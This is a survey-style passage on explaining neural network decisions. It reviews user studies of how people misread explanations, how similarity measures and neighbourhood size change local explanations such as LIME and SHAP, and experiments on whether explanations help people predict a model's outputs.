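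Sieker, Junker and colleagues (2024), in *The Illusion of Competence*, tested whether explanations expose a defect in real neural networks. The networks answered questions about pictures and explained each answer in a sentence. For half of the items, the researchers secretly gave the networks a greyscale version, while participants always saw the picture in colour. They used only questions that a network answered correctly with colour and wrongly without it. Eighty people saw only the answers, and another 80 also saw the explanations.

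The researchers expected the explanations to reveal that the networks could not see colour. Instead, participants who saw them rated the networks higher on every ability, including recognising colours. For the greyscale items, the networks' average colour ratings ranged from 1.69 to 1.84 out of 5 without explanations and from 1.93 to 2.36 with them. Some explanations mentioned colours that the network had not received and had apparently guessed. One explanation was that "the trees are green and the grass is dry".

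Even with explanations, participants rated the networks poorly when the answers were wrong. The study's design also made the defect hard to spot, because everyone saw a mixture of colour and greyscale items from several networks. The explanations should have made it easier to spot, but they made the networks look slightly better instead.

### Reading what is not there

A reader can understand everything in an explanation and still draw conclusions that it does not support. Xuan, Small and colleagues (2023), in *Comprehension Is a Double-Edged Sword*, tested this with 200 crowd workers in the United Kingdom, using logistic regressions and decision trees that predicted the risk of chronic disease. Because these models are transparent, the researchers could be sure that any misunderstanding did not come from an unfaithful explanation.

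Each participant saw four kinds of explanation: a ranking of features for the whole model, a chart of how the prediction for one person would change with two features, a counterfactual, and the model itself. For each explanation, they judged two statements. The explanation gave enough information to confirm or refute one statement but not the other. Participants could answer "true", "false" or "cannot infer".

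For the first kind of statement, accuracy was 85 per cent with the chart, 68 per cent with the ranking, 53 per cent with the counterfactual and 50 per cent with the model itself. For the second kind, where "cannot infer" was always correct, the highest accuracy was 39 per cent, with the counterfactual. The chart and the ranking were the easiest to understand, but participants were also especially likely to overinterpret them. Participants who did well on the first kind of statement did no better on the second.

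People who wrongly answered "true" or "false" to the second kind of statement were, on average, more confident than those who recognised that they could not tell. The difference was significant for the ranking and for the model itself.

Some participants may have relied on general knowledge. A ranking of features does not show whether a higher body mass index raises the predicted risk, but most people would assume that it does. Participants chose "cannot infer" for only about two of eight questions, although it was correct for four. People taking a quiz may be reluctant to choose such an answer.

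People also misread global explanations, including the ranking and the model itself. For instance, they use a ranking for the whole model to draw conclusions about one person. This weakens the case against single-decision explanations in particular. An auditor who replaces them with a global chart may just make a different kind of mistake.

Xuan, Sokol and Hettiachchi (2026) reported in *Explanation Navigator* how people arrive at these mistakes. They interviewed nine people with no training in machine learning about a three-layer neural network that scored applications for a higher credit limit. The interviewees saw three explanations of one applicant's score: SHAP attributions, a counterfactual, and individual conditional expectation (ICE) curves, which show how the applicant's score would change if one feature changed and the others stayed the same.

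All nine correctly interpreted what each explanation showed directly, but when a question went beyond that, they rarely realised that they could not answer it from the explanation. All nine used the slope or shape of the ICE curves to judge which features had contributed most to the current score. Seven assumed that the features in the counterfactual were the most important ones. Four thought a negative attribution showed which way to change the feature. "We need to increase them", one said of three features with negative attributions.

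This last inference fails if, for example, the network gives its highest scores to people who have had about five loans and lower scores to those with fewer or more. Someone who has had nine gets a negative attribution for the number of loans, but taking out a tenth would lower the score further. The attribution compares the current value with a baseline and does not show what would happen if the value went up.

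Xuan and colleagues call such explanations "leaky" because they hide the details of how the method works, yet readers need some of those details to know which conclusions are safe. All nine interviewees also assumed that one applicant's curves would apply to other applicants.

### Can better presentation prevent this?

Defenders of single-decision explanations can reply that the problem is how designers present them. On this view, readers would stop drawing the wrong conclusions if they saw more cases, were told the explanation's limits, or could ask questions about it.

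More explanations help only readers who are willing to learn from them. Zhou and colleagues simulated two ways of generalising from 1, 10 or 30 randomly chosen SHAP explanations. One simulated reader relied only on the data and expected future attributions to fall in the range that covered most of those seen so far. The other also relied on prior beliefs, such as that words like "for" hardly matter. The table shows the validity of the resulting rules, in per cent.

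| Reader and rule | 1 explanation | 10 explanations | 30 explanations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follows the data, positive words | 45 | 75 | 82 |
| Follows the data, words like "for" | 73 | 84 | 86 |
| Relies on beliefs, positive words | 63 | 71 | 66 |
| Relies on beliefs, words like "for" | 58 | 56 | 57 |

The reader who followed the data improved a lot, but partly by becoming vaguer, as sharpness for positive words fell from 56 to 26 per cent. The reader with prior beliefs hardly improved. Real people also tend to start with beliefs. The lenders in the study by Chromik and colleagues overestimated their understanding after seeing at least 16 explained cases.

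Adding other kinds of explanation did not reliably help either. In the next stage of the interviews, Xuan, Sokol and Hettiachchi showed people all three explanations side by side. Together, these contained the answer to every question, but many interviewees stuck to the explanation they liked best, took apparent agreement with the other two as confirmation and ignored what did not fit. A chatbot that supplied the right explanation for each question did not reliably correct earlier misreadings, because it never pointed out what was wrong with them.

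The researchers therefore built a chatbot, also called Explanation Navigator, that tells users when an explanation cannot answer their question. A language model works out what the user wants to know, then checks a prepared description of the explanation on the screen to see whether that explanation can answer it. If not, the chatbot says why and presents another explanation that can. Ordinary software computes the explanations, so the language model does not make up the numbers.

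They tested it with 316 people, who saw either SHAP attributions or ICE curves. One group received only the explanation and a short note on what it shows. Another used a version of the chatbot that stated the limits but offered no further explanation, and a third used the full version. Those with a chatbot had to ask it at least five questions about each of two applicants. Everyone then answered ten questions about two new applicants, without using the chatbot. Six of the ten could not be answered from the explanation. The table shows how often participants recognised this, in per cent.

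| Explanation | Short note only | Chatbot that states limits | Full chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|
| SHAP attributions | 28.7 | 49.7 | 65.7 |
| ICE curves | 16.4 | 34.3 | 60.6 |

The result is good evidence that people can learn to avoid these misreadings after only about seven minutes with the full chatbot. With SHAP attributions, their accuracy on the answerable questions also rose, from 67.6 to 80.4 per cent, so they had not simply learned to answer "cannot tell" every time.

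The new experiment also supports Xuan and colleagues' doubt, raised in the 2023 study, that stating limits might not be enough because every explanation leaves out too much to list. Stating limits in response to people's own questions helped, but people still missed half of the unanswerable questions about SHAP attributions and two thirds of those about ICE curves.

Even with the full chatbot, participants missed more than a third of the unanswerable questions. They took the test straight after the conversation, so the experiment didn't measure how long the benefit lasts. They also had to ask ten questions, which few refused applicants would do unprompted. No group used a chatbot that offered further explanations without stating limits, so the evidence that both parts are necessary comes mainly from the nine interviews.

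The test measured whether people knew the limits of an explanation, not whether they understood the network. Only two of the six unanswerable questions were about other applicants or the model as a whole, and the accuracy figures combine those two with questions about the same applicant. The experiment therefore gives only indirect evidence about the critics' main complaint, that people generalise from one decision to the whole model.

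The chatbot's success also partly supports the critics. By the researchers' count, 77.5 per cent of the questions participants asked it went beyond the explanation on the screen. Better presentation could stop people from reading an answer into that explanation, but the chatbot often had to show them a different explanation to answer their questions.

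## How similarity and sampling set the amount of context

An explanation of one applicant's score usually holds for some other applicants but not all. Xuan, Sokol and Hettiachchi showed their interviewees explanations that did not include the range in which they held.

Almost every explanation of a decision draws on other cases, real or artificial, so somebody has to decide which cases to use and how many. Advocates of the different scopes disagree about who should decide. In LIME, the choice depends on a software setting that a refused applicant is unlikely to know about. SHAP normally compares the applicant with a whole population. People who favour explaining a decision through similar ones would rather have an analyst choose and examine the cases.

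### The choices in Context Sight

Yuan and Bertini reviewed 20 papers that use other cases to understand or debug a model, and categorised the choices involved in building a context. One choice is how to measure similarity. For example, photographs can be compared by their raw colour values or by the activations they produce in a network's last layer. The context may contain only cases with the same output as the instance, only cases with a different output (such as counterfactuals), or the nearest cases regardless of output. The cases can be real or generated. The reader may see them one by one, as a distribution, or summarised in a sentence, for example that a diabetes model predicts "healthy" for people under 30 with a body mass index under 35.

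| Choice | LIME | Nearest neighbours in the study by Nguyen and colleagues | Context Sight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Similarity | Raw data | Network's representations | Raw data |
| Output | Any | Same class | Analyst decides |
| Source | Generated | Real | Both |
| Summary | Linear model | Individual cases | Table, charts and short text |

The taxonomy has no separate entry for the number of cases, which can matter as much as any of these choices.

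In Yuan and Bertini's loan example, a small neural network predicts with 72.67 per cent accuracy whether people with a home equity line of credit will default. It wrongly predicts that the applicant mentioned earlier, who has a balance on 80 per cent of accounts, will default. When the analyst picks this applicant, Context Sight finds similar applicants in the training data and generates counterfactuals. For each feature, it then draws one axis comparing the applicant with a counterfactual, and two more showing the similar applicants from the predicted class and from the correct class.

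The counterfactual suggests that the network's threshold for the percentage of accounts with a balance is too low. A possible reason is that more neighbours in the "default" class than in the other class have values around 80. The tool also shows the analyst feature ranges in which the network's predictions for the context are consistent.

These two clues fit together well, but they come from one applicant and one set of neighbours, and a different set might have suggested another cause. Yuan and Bertini planned to observe practitioners using the tool but had not yet done so, and they acknowledged that nobody knew how practitioners use context.

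### Similar in the data or similar to the network

Context Sight uses a distance for tables that mix numbers and categories. For a number, it divides the difference between two applicants by the feature's range. For a category, the distance is 0 if they match and 1 if they don't. The total distance is the square root of the sum of the squared feature distances. Applicants with balances on 80 and 60 per cent of their accounts are therefore 0.2 apart on that feature, and applicants with different job types are 1 apart on job type, even if the network doesn't use it.

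Rasouli, Yu and Jiménez-Ruiz (2023), in *Interpreting Categorical Data Classifiers using Explanation-based Locality*, use the model to determine the distance between categories instead. For a model that predicts income, they calculated how much each level of education raised or lowered the predicted chance of a high salary. University degrees raised it and school grades lowered it, so a bachelor's degree counts as closer to a master's than to tenth grade. However, these effects are averages over many people, so two categories with the same average effect can have different effects on the predictions for people like the applicant.

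Adhikari, Tax and colleagues (2019), in *LEAFAGE*, derive a distance from a linear model that they fit near the instance z. If w contains the linear model's weights, the distance from z to another case t is

b(t) = |w · (t − z)| × ‖t − z‖.

They give the example of a model that values houses by area and ignores age. Let z be at (0, 0) in standardised area and age, and let the weights be (1, 0). In the raw data, a house at (1, 0.2) is nearer to z than one at (0.1, 1.5), with distances of about 1.0 and 1.5. By the new measure, the distances are 1.02 and 0.15, so the order is reversed. The measure includes the factor ‖t − z‖ because the linear model holds only near z. But the factor has no effect when a house has exactly the same area as z, because the distance is then zero however much their ages differ.

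For images, designers more often compare representations, so the choice of layer affects which images count as similar. Liu and Arık (2020) found in *Explaining Deep Neural Networks using Unsupervised Clustering* that early layers of an image network group pictures by colour and outline, such as a cat and a frog in similar greyish greens, while late layers group pictures of the same class even if they look different.

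Liu and Arık combined several layers into one measure of similarity and asked 18 people to pick the training image most similar to a given picture. In each of 316 trials, people chose from 12 images, three from each of four sources. They picked an image found by the combined measure 130 times and one found by the last layer alone 56 times. Readers will probably find the combined measure's neighbours more convincing, but those neighbours are not necessarily a better guide to how the network decided, because its output depends directly on the last layer.

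In *Evaluation of Similarity-Based Explanations*, Hanawa, Yokoi and colleagues (2020) tested 14 similarity measures on images, text and tabular data. Their randomisation test ranks the training cases by similarity to a test case, once using the trained model and once using a model with random parameters. If the rankings are much the same, the measure does not reflect what the model has learned. Their class test checks whether the most similar training case belongs to the class the model predicted. For the subclass test, they merged the original classes at random into two large ones, trained a model on those, and checked whether the most similar case came from the same original class. A prediction for a cat, for example, should be supported by another cat, not by a frog from the same merged class. The table gives average success rates for some of the measures, in per cent.

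| Similarity measure | Randomisation test | Class test | Subclass test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distance in the raw data | Failed | 61.5 | 64.4 |
| Distance in the last hidden layer | Passed | 88.0 | 63.1 |
| Cosine, last hidden layer | Passed | 88.8 | 63.6 |
| Cosine, all hidden layers | Failed | 87.1 | 73.8 |
| Dot product, last hidden layer | Failed | 57.9 | 28.4 |
| Cosine of gradients | Passed | 99.6 | 75.3 |

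Cosine similarity depends only on the angle between two vectors, whereas the dot product also grows with their lengths. Suppose a test case has the representation (1, 0). A training case at (0.9, 0.1) points in almost the same direction, but its dot product with the test case is only 0.9. Another at (2, 10) points in a very different direction but has a dot product of 2, so it ranks as more similar by that measure. Hanawa and colleagues found that a few cases with very long vectors ranked as most similar to many different test cases.

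The most successful measure compares the directions in which training on each of the two cases would change the model's parameters. Hanawa and colleagues recommend it, but its score on the class test is near-perfect partly because these directions depend on the cases' class labels. In the subclass test, where the labels do not identify the original class, it was only slightly better than the cosine over all hidden layers.

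Distance in the raw data fails the randomisation test by definition, because it does not depend on the model. Context Sight's distance would fail for the same reason. This is a serious fault if the analyst wants to know which applicants the network treats alike, but not if the question is whether the training data contained enough applicants like this one.

### Number, threshold and width

After choosing a distance measure, an analyst can control the amount of context in three common ways. One is to take the k nearest cases, which fixes the number of cases but not how far away they are. The 20 nearest neighbours of a typical applicant may be almost identical to that applicant, while those of a self-employed millionaire with three bankruptcies may have little in common with that person. *Consensus dimension reduction via multi-view learning* (2025), a statistics paper, avoids nearest neighbours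 for this reason.

It uses a distance threshold instead, which takes every case within a set distance. This guarantees that the cases are close but not that there are enough of them. The typical applicant might have hundreds of neighbours within the threshold, while the millionaire might have none.

The remaining option is LIME's kernel width s, which gives a case at distance d the weight

w = exp(−d²/s²).

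Since no weight is ever exactly zero, counting the cases would be misleading. Statisticians use the effective number of cases,

n_eff = (Σw)² / Σw²,

which equals the actual number if all weights are the same and approaches 1 if a single case dominates. The table shows the weights for four cases.

| Distance | Weight if s = 1 | Weight if s = 3 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 0.37 | 0.89 |
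| 2 | 0.02 | 0.64 |
| 3 | 0.0001 | 0.37 |
| Effective number of cases | 1.7 | 3.6 |

The explanation depends almost entirely on the instance and its closest neighbour at the smaller width, while all four cases contribute at the larger one. The effective number does not measure how similar the cases are to the instance. Twenty equally weighted cases have an effective number of 20 whether they are near the instance or far from it, so a reader also needs to know the distances.

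### When more context reverses the answer

A larger context can change the direction of a feature's effect. Suppose a network's output depends on a single feature as f(x) = x³ − 3x, and the instance is at x = 0. The straight line that best fits f between −r and r, by least squares, has the slope

∫ x f(x) dx / ∫ x² dx = −3 + 3r²/5,

with both integrals taken from −r to r. Its typical (root mean square) error is about 0.15r³.

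| r | Slope of the best line | Typical error |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | −2.85 | 0.02 |
| 1 | −2.4 | 0.15 |
| 2 | −0.6 | 1.2 |
| 2.24 | 0 | 1.7 |
| 3 | +2.4 | 4.1 |

At r = 1, the explanation is that raising x lowers the output, while at r = 3 it is that raising x increases the output by just as much. Both accurately summarize their own range, because f falls near zero but is much higher at x = 3 than at x = −3. A reader who sees only "+2.4" will still be wrong about the effect of a small increase from zero.

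In between, at r = √5 ≈ 2.24, the line is flat and the feature seems not to matter. The same can happen in LIME. *Explaining the Explainer* (2020) proved that important features can disappear from LIME's explanation of a linear model when one setting changes, and *Looking Deeper into Tabular LIME* (2020) showed that a coefficient can cancel to zero at certain kernel widths.

A width and a radius of the same size also give different slopes. If the cases are spread evenly and weighted as in LIME, with width s, the slope in this example is −3 + 3s²/2. It changes sign at s ≈ 1.41, whereas with a radius r it changes sign at r ≈ 2.24.

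SHAP's equivalent of this setting is the population with which it compares the instance. Ghalebikesabi, Ter-Minassian and colleagues (2021), in *On Locality of Local Explanation Models*, replace the whole population with nearby cases. To find the value of a set of features S, their method, Neighbourhood SHAP, takes those features from the applicant and the rest from a reference case x_i. It then averages the outputs with weights that fall with distance:

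v(S) = Σ_i d_i f(x_S, x_i) / Σ_i d_i, with d_i = exp(−D_i²/s²),

where D_i is the distance between the applicant and the reference case on the features outside S. If s is very large, all the weights are equal and the result is ordinary SHAP. As s approaches zero, every attribution does too, because the applicant is then compared only with near copies. Too little context thus leaves nothing to explain.

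Ghalebikesabi and colleagues tried this on a model of daily bicycle rentals. For one hot day, ordinary SHAP gave temperature a positive attribution, since the model predicts more rentals on warm days than on average ones. The attribution became negative when they compared the day only with similar days. Both attributions fit the data, since temperature and rentals had a correlation of +0.47 across all days but −0.08 among days about as hot as this one. A correlation so close to zero is weak evidence that heat deters cyclists, but it shows that the general trend does not continue on hot days.

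Similarly, for house prices in Boston, the share of lower-status residents lowered one house's predicted price relative to all houses but raised it relative to similar ones. The corresponding correlations were −0.76 across all houses and +0.15 among houses with almost the same share.

The bicycle model was an ensemble of decision trees, but the calculation needs only a model's outputs, so it also works for neural networks. As with baselines, whoever gives the explanation needs to state which comparison it uses.

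Neighbourhood SHAP still explains a single output. Ghalebikesabi and colleagues also averaged ordinary SHAP values over an instance's neighbours, which explains the neighbourhood as a whole. One example was a 42-year-old with a high income, although the model had put the chance of that at only 9 per cent. In the explanation for this person, age had a positive attribution and education a negative one. Both signs were reversed in the average over similar people, so the single explanation was not typical of them for either feature.

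### Why a narrower kernel may not be enough

Laugel and colleagues (2018), in *Defining Locality for Surrogates in Post-hoc Interpretablity*, found that reducing LIME's kernel width does less to make its explanations local than one might expect. They trained a random forest on two classes of points that form interlocking half-moons. The boundary between the classes curves, so its direction near one point can differ from its overall direction. Near the point they explained, the boundary was close to vertical, so the horizontal feature decided the class. LIME's line was much less steep because it partly followed the overall boundary, and a feature that mattered across the data therefore obscured the one that mattered most locally.

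Laugel and colleagues then tuned LIME's width to each data set. LIME still imitated the models near the instance less accurately than their own method, which draws samples around the nearest part of the decision boundary. They attribute this to LIME drawing samples from the whole input space and only afterwards giving the distant ones less weight.

The effective number of cases shows how severe this problem can be. Suppose an applicant is average on nine independent, standardised features, and LIME draws 5,000 samples from a normal distribution for each feature. LIME's default kernel width is 0.75 times the square root of the number of features, or 2.25 here, which gives an effective number of about 3,400. The explanation then draws on most of the population and is hardly local. With a width of 0.5, the effective number is about 4, which is too few to estimate nine coefficients reliably.

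Drawing samples from the neighbourhood itself is therefore better. Shrestha, Dubey and Liu (2025), in *Beyond Linear Surrogates*, compared LIME with two methods that do this. LEMON fits a straight line to the samples, and their own method, HF-LIME, fits a line with bends. The table shows each method's typical error in imitating the probabilities from a neural network trained on diabetes data with nine features.

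| Kernel width | LIME | LEMON | HF-LIME |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.018 | 0.015 | 0.001 |
| 0.5 | 0.068 | 0.031 | 0.017 |
| 1.0 | 0.068 | 0.061 | 0.055 |
| 2.25 (LIME's default) | 0.242 | 0.145 | 0.139 |
| 4.0 | 0.465 | 0.192 | 0.185 |

At the default width, nearly all of the improvement comes from sampling rather than the bends. At a width of 0.5, the bends also help, but they make the explanation harder to read.

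The errors in different rows are not comparable, because each width has its own test region. In a tiny region the network's output barely changes, so even a poor imitation has a small error. The comparison is probably also unfair to LIME at large widths. For a network trained on wine data, LIME's error at a width of 4 was 0.811, although always predicting 0.5 would give an error of at most 0.5. The test points were likely spread far beyond the samples LIME used to fit its line.

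*Target-Model Skill in Explainable AI* (2026) separates a neighbourhood's two roles into a fitting distribution, which supplies the cases for building an explanation, and an evaluation distribution, which supplies the cases for checking it. The two distributions can differ, and the right evaluation distribution depends on whether the explanation is about plausible applicants or hypothetical changes to one applicant.

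Laugel and colleagues sample around the decision boundary within a sphere of fixed radius, but Adhikari and colleagues object that this radius can also be too small or too large. Their method instead finds the nearest training case with the opposite prediction and takes a fixed number of cases from each class around it. On artificial data with heavily overlapping classes, this raised the average accuracy score for a random forest from LIME's 61.4 to 67.4, where 50 is chance and 100 is perfect. For linear classifiers, LIME was already almost perfect, and the new method was no better or slightly worse.

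If an applicant is far from the boundary, both methods explain the decision with cases quite unlike that applicant. These cases show what separates refusals from acceptances, but not how the network treats applicants like this one.

### What a principled choice of size would need

*Green LIME* (2025) describes the right kernel width as still under discussion. There cannot be one answer for every purpose. Samel and Chu, in *Contextual Model Interpretation*, make this explicit by searching loan data for groups in which the importance of the features differs from that in the larger group they came from. They score a group C by

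difference in importance × (log |C|)^λ,

where |C| is the number of cases in it. Suppose one group has 100 applicants and a difference of 0.8, and another has 10,000 applicants and a difference of 0.5. With λ = 0, size is irrelevant and the small group wins. With λ = 1, the scores are about 3.7 and 4.6, so the large group wins. Samel and Chu recommend a small λ for finding unusual errors and a large one for general trends. An analyst has to know which of these is the aim before any formula can help.

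How far an explanation applies depends on more than its aim. In *Trust Regions for Explanations via Black-Box Probabilistic Certification*, Dhurandhar, Haldar and colleagues (2024) look for the largest region around an instance in which an existing explanation stays accurate enough. In the cubic example, the slope at x = 0 is −3, and the line −3x differs from f by |x³|. The explanation therefore holds from −1 to 1 if the analyst tolerates an error of 1, and from −2 to 2 if the tolerance is 8.

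Nobody can check every point for a real network, so the method tests samples from a region, enlarging the region if they all pass and shrinking it if one fails. If 1 per cent of the region breaks the tolerance, 500 random samples will miss the problem only about 0.7 per cent of the time, but if only one point in 100,000 breaks it, they will miss the problem 99.5 per cent of the time. A more efficient version concentrates its samples where the explanation has been least accurate so far.

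*Guarantee Regions for Local Explanations* (Havasi, Parbhoo and Doshi-Velez, 2024) describes such a region by an interval for each feature. This would suit readers well because a loan applicant could see that an explanation applies to, for example, people with two to five late payments.

Checking the worst point is stricter than checking the average error, and it can catch errors that the average hides. *Target-Model Skill in Explainable AI* points out that the overall error is a weighted average of the errors in different parts of the neighbourhood. If the applicants most like the one in question make up 2 per cent of the neighbourhood, an explanation can be wrong about all of them and still have an error rate of only 2 per cent.

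A region can also be too small. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg (2024), in *Auditing Local Explanations is Hard*, point out that an explanation covering only the instance itself is perfectly accurate and worthless. They consider an auditor who sees a lender's decisions and explanations for a sample of applicants but has no access to the network. To check an explanation, the auditor needs other applicants in the region where it is meant to hold. A sample of 10,000 will include about ten applicants from a region that contains one in 1,000, but probably none from a region that contains one in a million. The sample size required is roughly inversely proportional to the region's share of the population.

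Explanations also need to be stable between runs. *Which LIME should I trust?* (2025) describes OptiLIME, which chooses a kernel width by balancing this stability against accuracy. Ghalebikesabi and colleagues suggest plotting the attributions over a range of widths, which takes little extra computation because the same model outputs can be reweighted for each width. Such a plot would show a change of sign like the one in the cubic example.

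*Training Neural Networks to be Locally Adaptive* (2026) is about statistical estimation, not explanation, but it suggests a rule for when to stop adding neighbours. The best number depends on how smooth the unknown function is and how many dimensions the data really have. With 10,000 cases and a fairly smooth function, the formula gives a number on the order of 100 in two dimensions but only about 6 in eight. Nobody knows these quantities in advance, so the rule adds neighbours until the estimates differ by more than a calculable margin. It does this separately for each point, because a function can be smooth in one place and erratic in another. An explanation tool could do the same for each applicant.

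Amoukou and Brunel calculate how much predictions worsen for each case when a feature is left out. They group cases with similar results, even if those cases are far apart in the raw data, and give every case in a group the same explanation. This avoids setting a distance around each case, but the number of groups still affects how many cases share an explanation.

Sometimes no size meets all the requirements. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg construct data on three nested spheres, with the middle sphere in one class and the inner and outer spheres in the other. For a case on the outer sphere, any linear explanation that applies within a ball either is wrong about at least a sixth of the cases it covers or covers at most 3^(1−d) of the population, where d is the number of features. With 20 features, that is less than one case in a billion. The example is artificial, but the same conflict can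 arise wherever a boundary curves in many dimensions. A tool that finds no acceptable size should report this to the user instead of using a default width.

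## Do single-decision explanations help people predict the model?

Even if a tool chooses an explanation's context carefully, the reader still has to learn something about the model from the explanation. A direct way to test this is to ask the reader to predict what the model will do next.

Researchers test this by asking participants to predict the model's outputs, either for new inputs (forward simulation) or for altered versions of an input they have already seen explained (counterfactual simulation). They compare the participants' accuracy with that of people who saw no explanations, or with the participants' own accuracy before they saw any.

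Single-decision explanations should be better suited to counterfactual simulation than to predicting decisions about new applicants. An altered application is usually close to the original, so the explanation may still hold, but a new applicant can be far from every case the reader has studied.

### How an explanation can give the answer away

In 2017, Finale Doshi-Velez and Been Kim proposed forward simulation, a test in which people see an input with its explanation and predict the model's output. Peter Hase and Mohit Bansal argue in *Evaluating Explainable AI* that this task is often trivial. A LIME explanation of a loan refusal, for example, can include the predicted probability of default, so participants can read off the answer. Hiding the number hardly helps if nearly all the bars in the chart point towards "default". In *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*, Colin, Fel and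 colleagues imagine an attribution method that encodes only the prediction, which would let people score perfectly without learning anything about how the model works.

Experimenters can avoid this by explaining only the examples that people study, not the inputs they are tested on. Counterfactual simulation is less prone to the problem because the explanation concerns the original input, whose output participants already know. The older design is still used in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (November 2026), which trains a second model to imitate the first and gives the second model explanations of the test inputs too.

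General knowledge can also inflate scores. If a model is right 90 per cent of the time, someone who ignores the explanations and answers every question correctly will predict 90 per cent of its outputs. Hase and Bansal therefore chose test cases so that their models were wrong on half of them. They also measured how well people predicted the models after studying the same examples without explanations, since examples alone can teach people a lot.

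### Five methods on text and tables

Hase and Bansal tested 32 undergraduates who had taken a course in computer science or statistics. One neural network classified excerpts from film reviews as positive or negative, and another predicted from census data whether someone earned over $50,000 a year. Each student worked with one data set and one of five kinds of explanation, and ten students returned for another combination.

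LIME gave the five most important features and their weights. Anchor gave a rule that makes the prediction very likely, such as the presence of a particular word. The prototype method used a network that classifies each input by finding the most similar typical case it has stored, and showed the student that case. The decision boundary method changed the input step by step until the output flipped. A composite method combined all four.

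In the forward test, students studied 16 examples with the correct labels and the network's outputs, then predicted its outputs on 16 or 32 new inputs without looking back at the examples. They studied the same 16 examples again with explanations and repeated their predictions. In the counterfactual test, they predicted the network's outputs for altered versions of 16 or 32 inputs, first without explanations of the originals and then with them. About half of the alterations changed the output.

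The table shows average accuracy before explanations, in per cent, and the change with each method, in percentage points. Each data set column combines both tests, and each test column combines both data sets.

| | Film reviews | Census data | Forward | Counterfactual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before explanations | 62.67 | 70.74 | 69.71 | 63.13 |
| LIME | +0.99 | +11.25 | +5.70 | +5.25 |
| Anchor | +1.71 | +5.01 | +0.86 | +5.66 |
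| Prototype | +3.68 | +1.68 | −2.64 | +9.53 |
| Decision boundary | −1.93 | +5.27 | −0.92 | +2.48 |
| Composite | +3.80 | +0.33 | −2.07 | +7.36 |

Only LIME's gain on census data (p = 0.014) and the prototype method's gain in the counterfactual test (p = 0.032) were statistically significant. With 20 comparisons, about one would reach significance by chance even if no method worked. But the margins of error were roughly 8 to 13 points either way, so the experiment may have been too small to detect worthwhile effects from several other methods.

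Colin and colleagues also criticise the order of the tests. Everyone made predictions first without explanations and then with them, so some of the improvement may come from practice. This makes the two significant gains less convincing. It also makes the other methods' results more disappointing, since participants had the same practice with those methods.

Four of the five methods did better in the counterfactual test than in the forward test, as one would expect if single-decision explanations hold only near the case they explain. But memory could also account for the difference. Students could see the explanations during the counterfactual test, while in the forward test they had to remember what they had learned from 16 examples, which some said was difficult.

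One example shows that explanations can fail even for inputs close to the original. The network had rated the review "A bittersweet film, simple in form but rich with human events" as positive. Replacing "bittersweet" with "teary", "rich" with "vibrant" and "human" with "devoid" made the output negative. Anchor's rule was that the word "bittersweet" makes a positive output likely, so it did not apply to the altered review. LIME gave each of the five words in its explanation a weight below 0.04, so students had no reason to expect that replacing three of them would change the output. After seeing explanations, students correctly predicted the output for the altered review only 7 times out of 13.

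### Where to look and what to look for

In 2022, Colin and colleagues published a larger experiment that tested six attribution methods for images, with data from 1,150 online workers. Each participant saw only one kind of heatmap, so practice could not favour any method. Participants studied five images with the network's answers and heatmaps, then predicted its answers for seven new images without heatmaps. They did this three times and could look back at the examples during the tests. One comparison group saw no heatmaps, and another saw heatmaps that marked the most eye-catching parts of each image, regardless of the network.

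Each of the three tasks had about 240 people in the final analysis, or 30 per group. One repeated the husky and wolf problem, with a network that relied on the background. Another used leaves from two plant families that people cannot tell apart by shape. The third used photographs of kit foxes and red foxes from ImageNet, which the network often confused. In the husky and wolf task and the fox task, the network was wrong about half of the images.

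The table shows accuracy averaged over the three rounds, in per cent. Asterisks mark significant improvements over seeing no heatmap.

| Heatmap shown with the examples | Huskies and wolves | Leaves | Foxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 61.6 | 75.2 | 59.9 |
| Unrelated to the network | 58.6 | 76.7 | 56.1 |
| Saliency (plain gradients) | 65.6 | 84.8* | 60.0 |
| Gradient times input | 65.7 | 79.6 | 56.7 |
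| Integrated gradients | 71.1 | 83.4* | 58.7 |
| SmoothGrad | 74.0* | 85.0* | 55.6 |
| Occlusion | 74.9* | 82.6 | 55.4 |
| Grad-CAM | 82.5* | 82.6 | 53.7 |

The husky and wolf results are much stronger evidence than the original experiment by Ribeiro and colleagues, which had no comparison group. People who saw Grad-CAM heatmaps predicted the network's answers correctly about 21 percentage points more often than people who saw none. For leaves, the best methods improved people's accuracy by 8 to 10 points. No method helped with foxes, and the Grad-CAM group scored lowest.

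Differences in faithfulness do not seem to explain this pattern. Colin and colleagues measured faithfulness by how far the network's score dropped when they deleted the highlighted pixels. The heatmaps for foxes were no less faithful than the others, and some of the most faithful methods were among the least useful on the two tasks where heatmaps helped. The fox heatmaps were also no more complicated than the others, judging by how well the image files compressed.

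Their preferred explanation is that a heatmap shows which part of the image the network uses, but not which features of that part matter. If the ears are highlighted, the viewer still doesn't know whether the network responds to their width, their colour or how pointed they are. This matters a lot for two foxes with similar ears, but hardly at all when the highlighted area is snow in one class and grass in the other. In support, they measured how similar the highlighted regions of the two classes looked, and found that heatmaps were less useful when the similarity was higher.

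This is plausible, but the evidence is a correlation across three tasks that also differ in other ways. The fox example also covers only one pair of classes. A more direct test would show some people a heatmap and others the same heatmap with a description of what the network responds to.

### When the explanation is known to be correct

In that experiment, the methods' heatmaps differed in appearance as well as faithfulness. To isolate the effect of faithfulness, Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*, simulated an AI whose reasons they knew exactly.

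Each generated curve had 200 points that wandered up and down at random, with a peak added if the curve was in class A and a valley added if it was in class B. The peak or valley was 30 points wide and could be anywhere on the curve. The random wandering produced similar shapes, so people could not easily find the added one by eye. The simulated AI always classified a curve by the added shape, and a heatmap showed where that shape was.

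One group of participants saw a heatmap centred on the right place. For the others, the researchers shifted it so that it overlapped with the added shape by only 85, 70 or 55 per cent. These shifts are small, since an overlap of 70 per cent means the heatmap was 9 points off on a curve of 200.

The 200 participants all had at least a bachelor's degree. They predicted the AI's classification of 20 curves with feedback, then of 20 test curves without it. They also saw heatmaps during the test, but these could not reveal the answer because they did not show whether the shape was a peak or a valley. Afterwards, participants described the pattern they thought the AI used.

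| Overlap (%) | Participants | Average accuracy in the test (%) | Named peaks or valleys as the pattern |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 51 | 69.0 | 14 |
| 85 | 51 | 62.5 | 17 |
| 70 | 50 | 54.4 | 4 |
| 55 | 48 | 52.5 | 2 |

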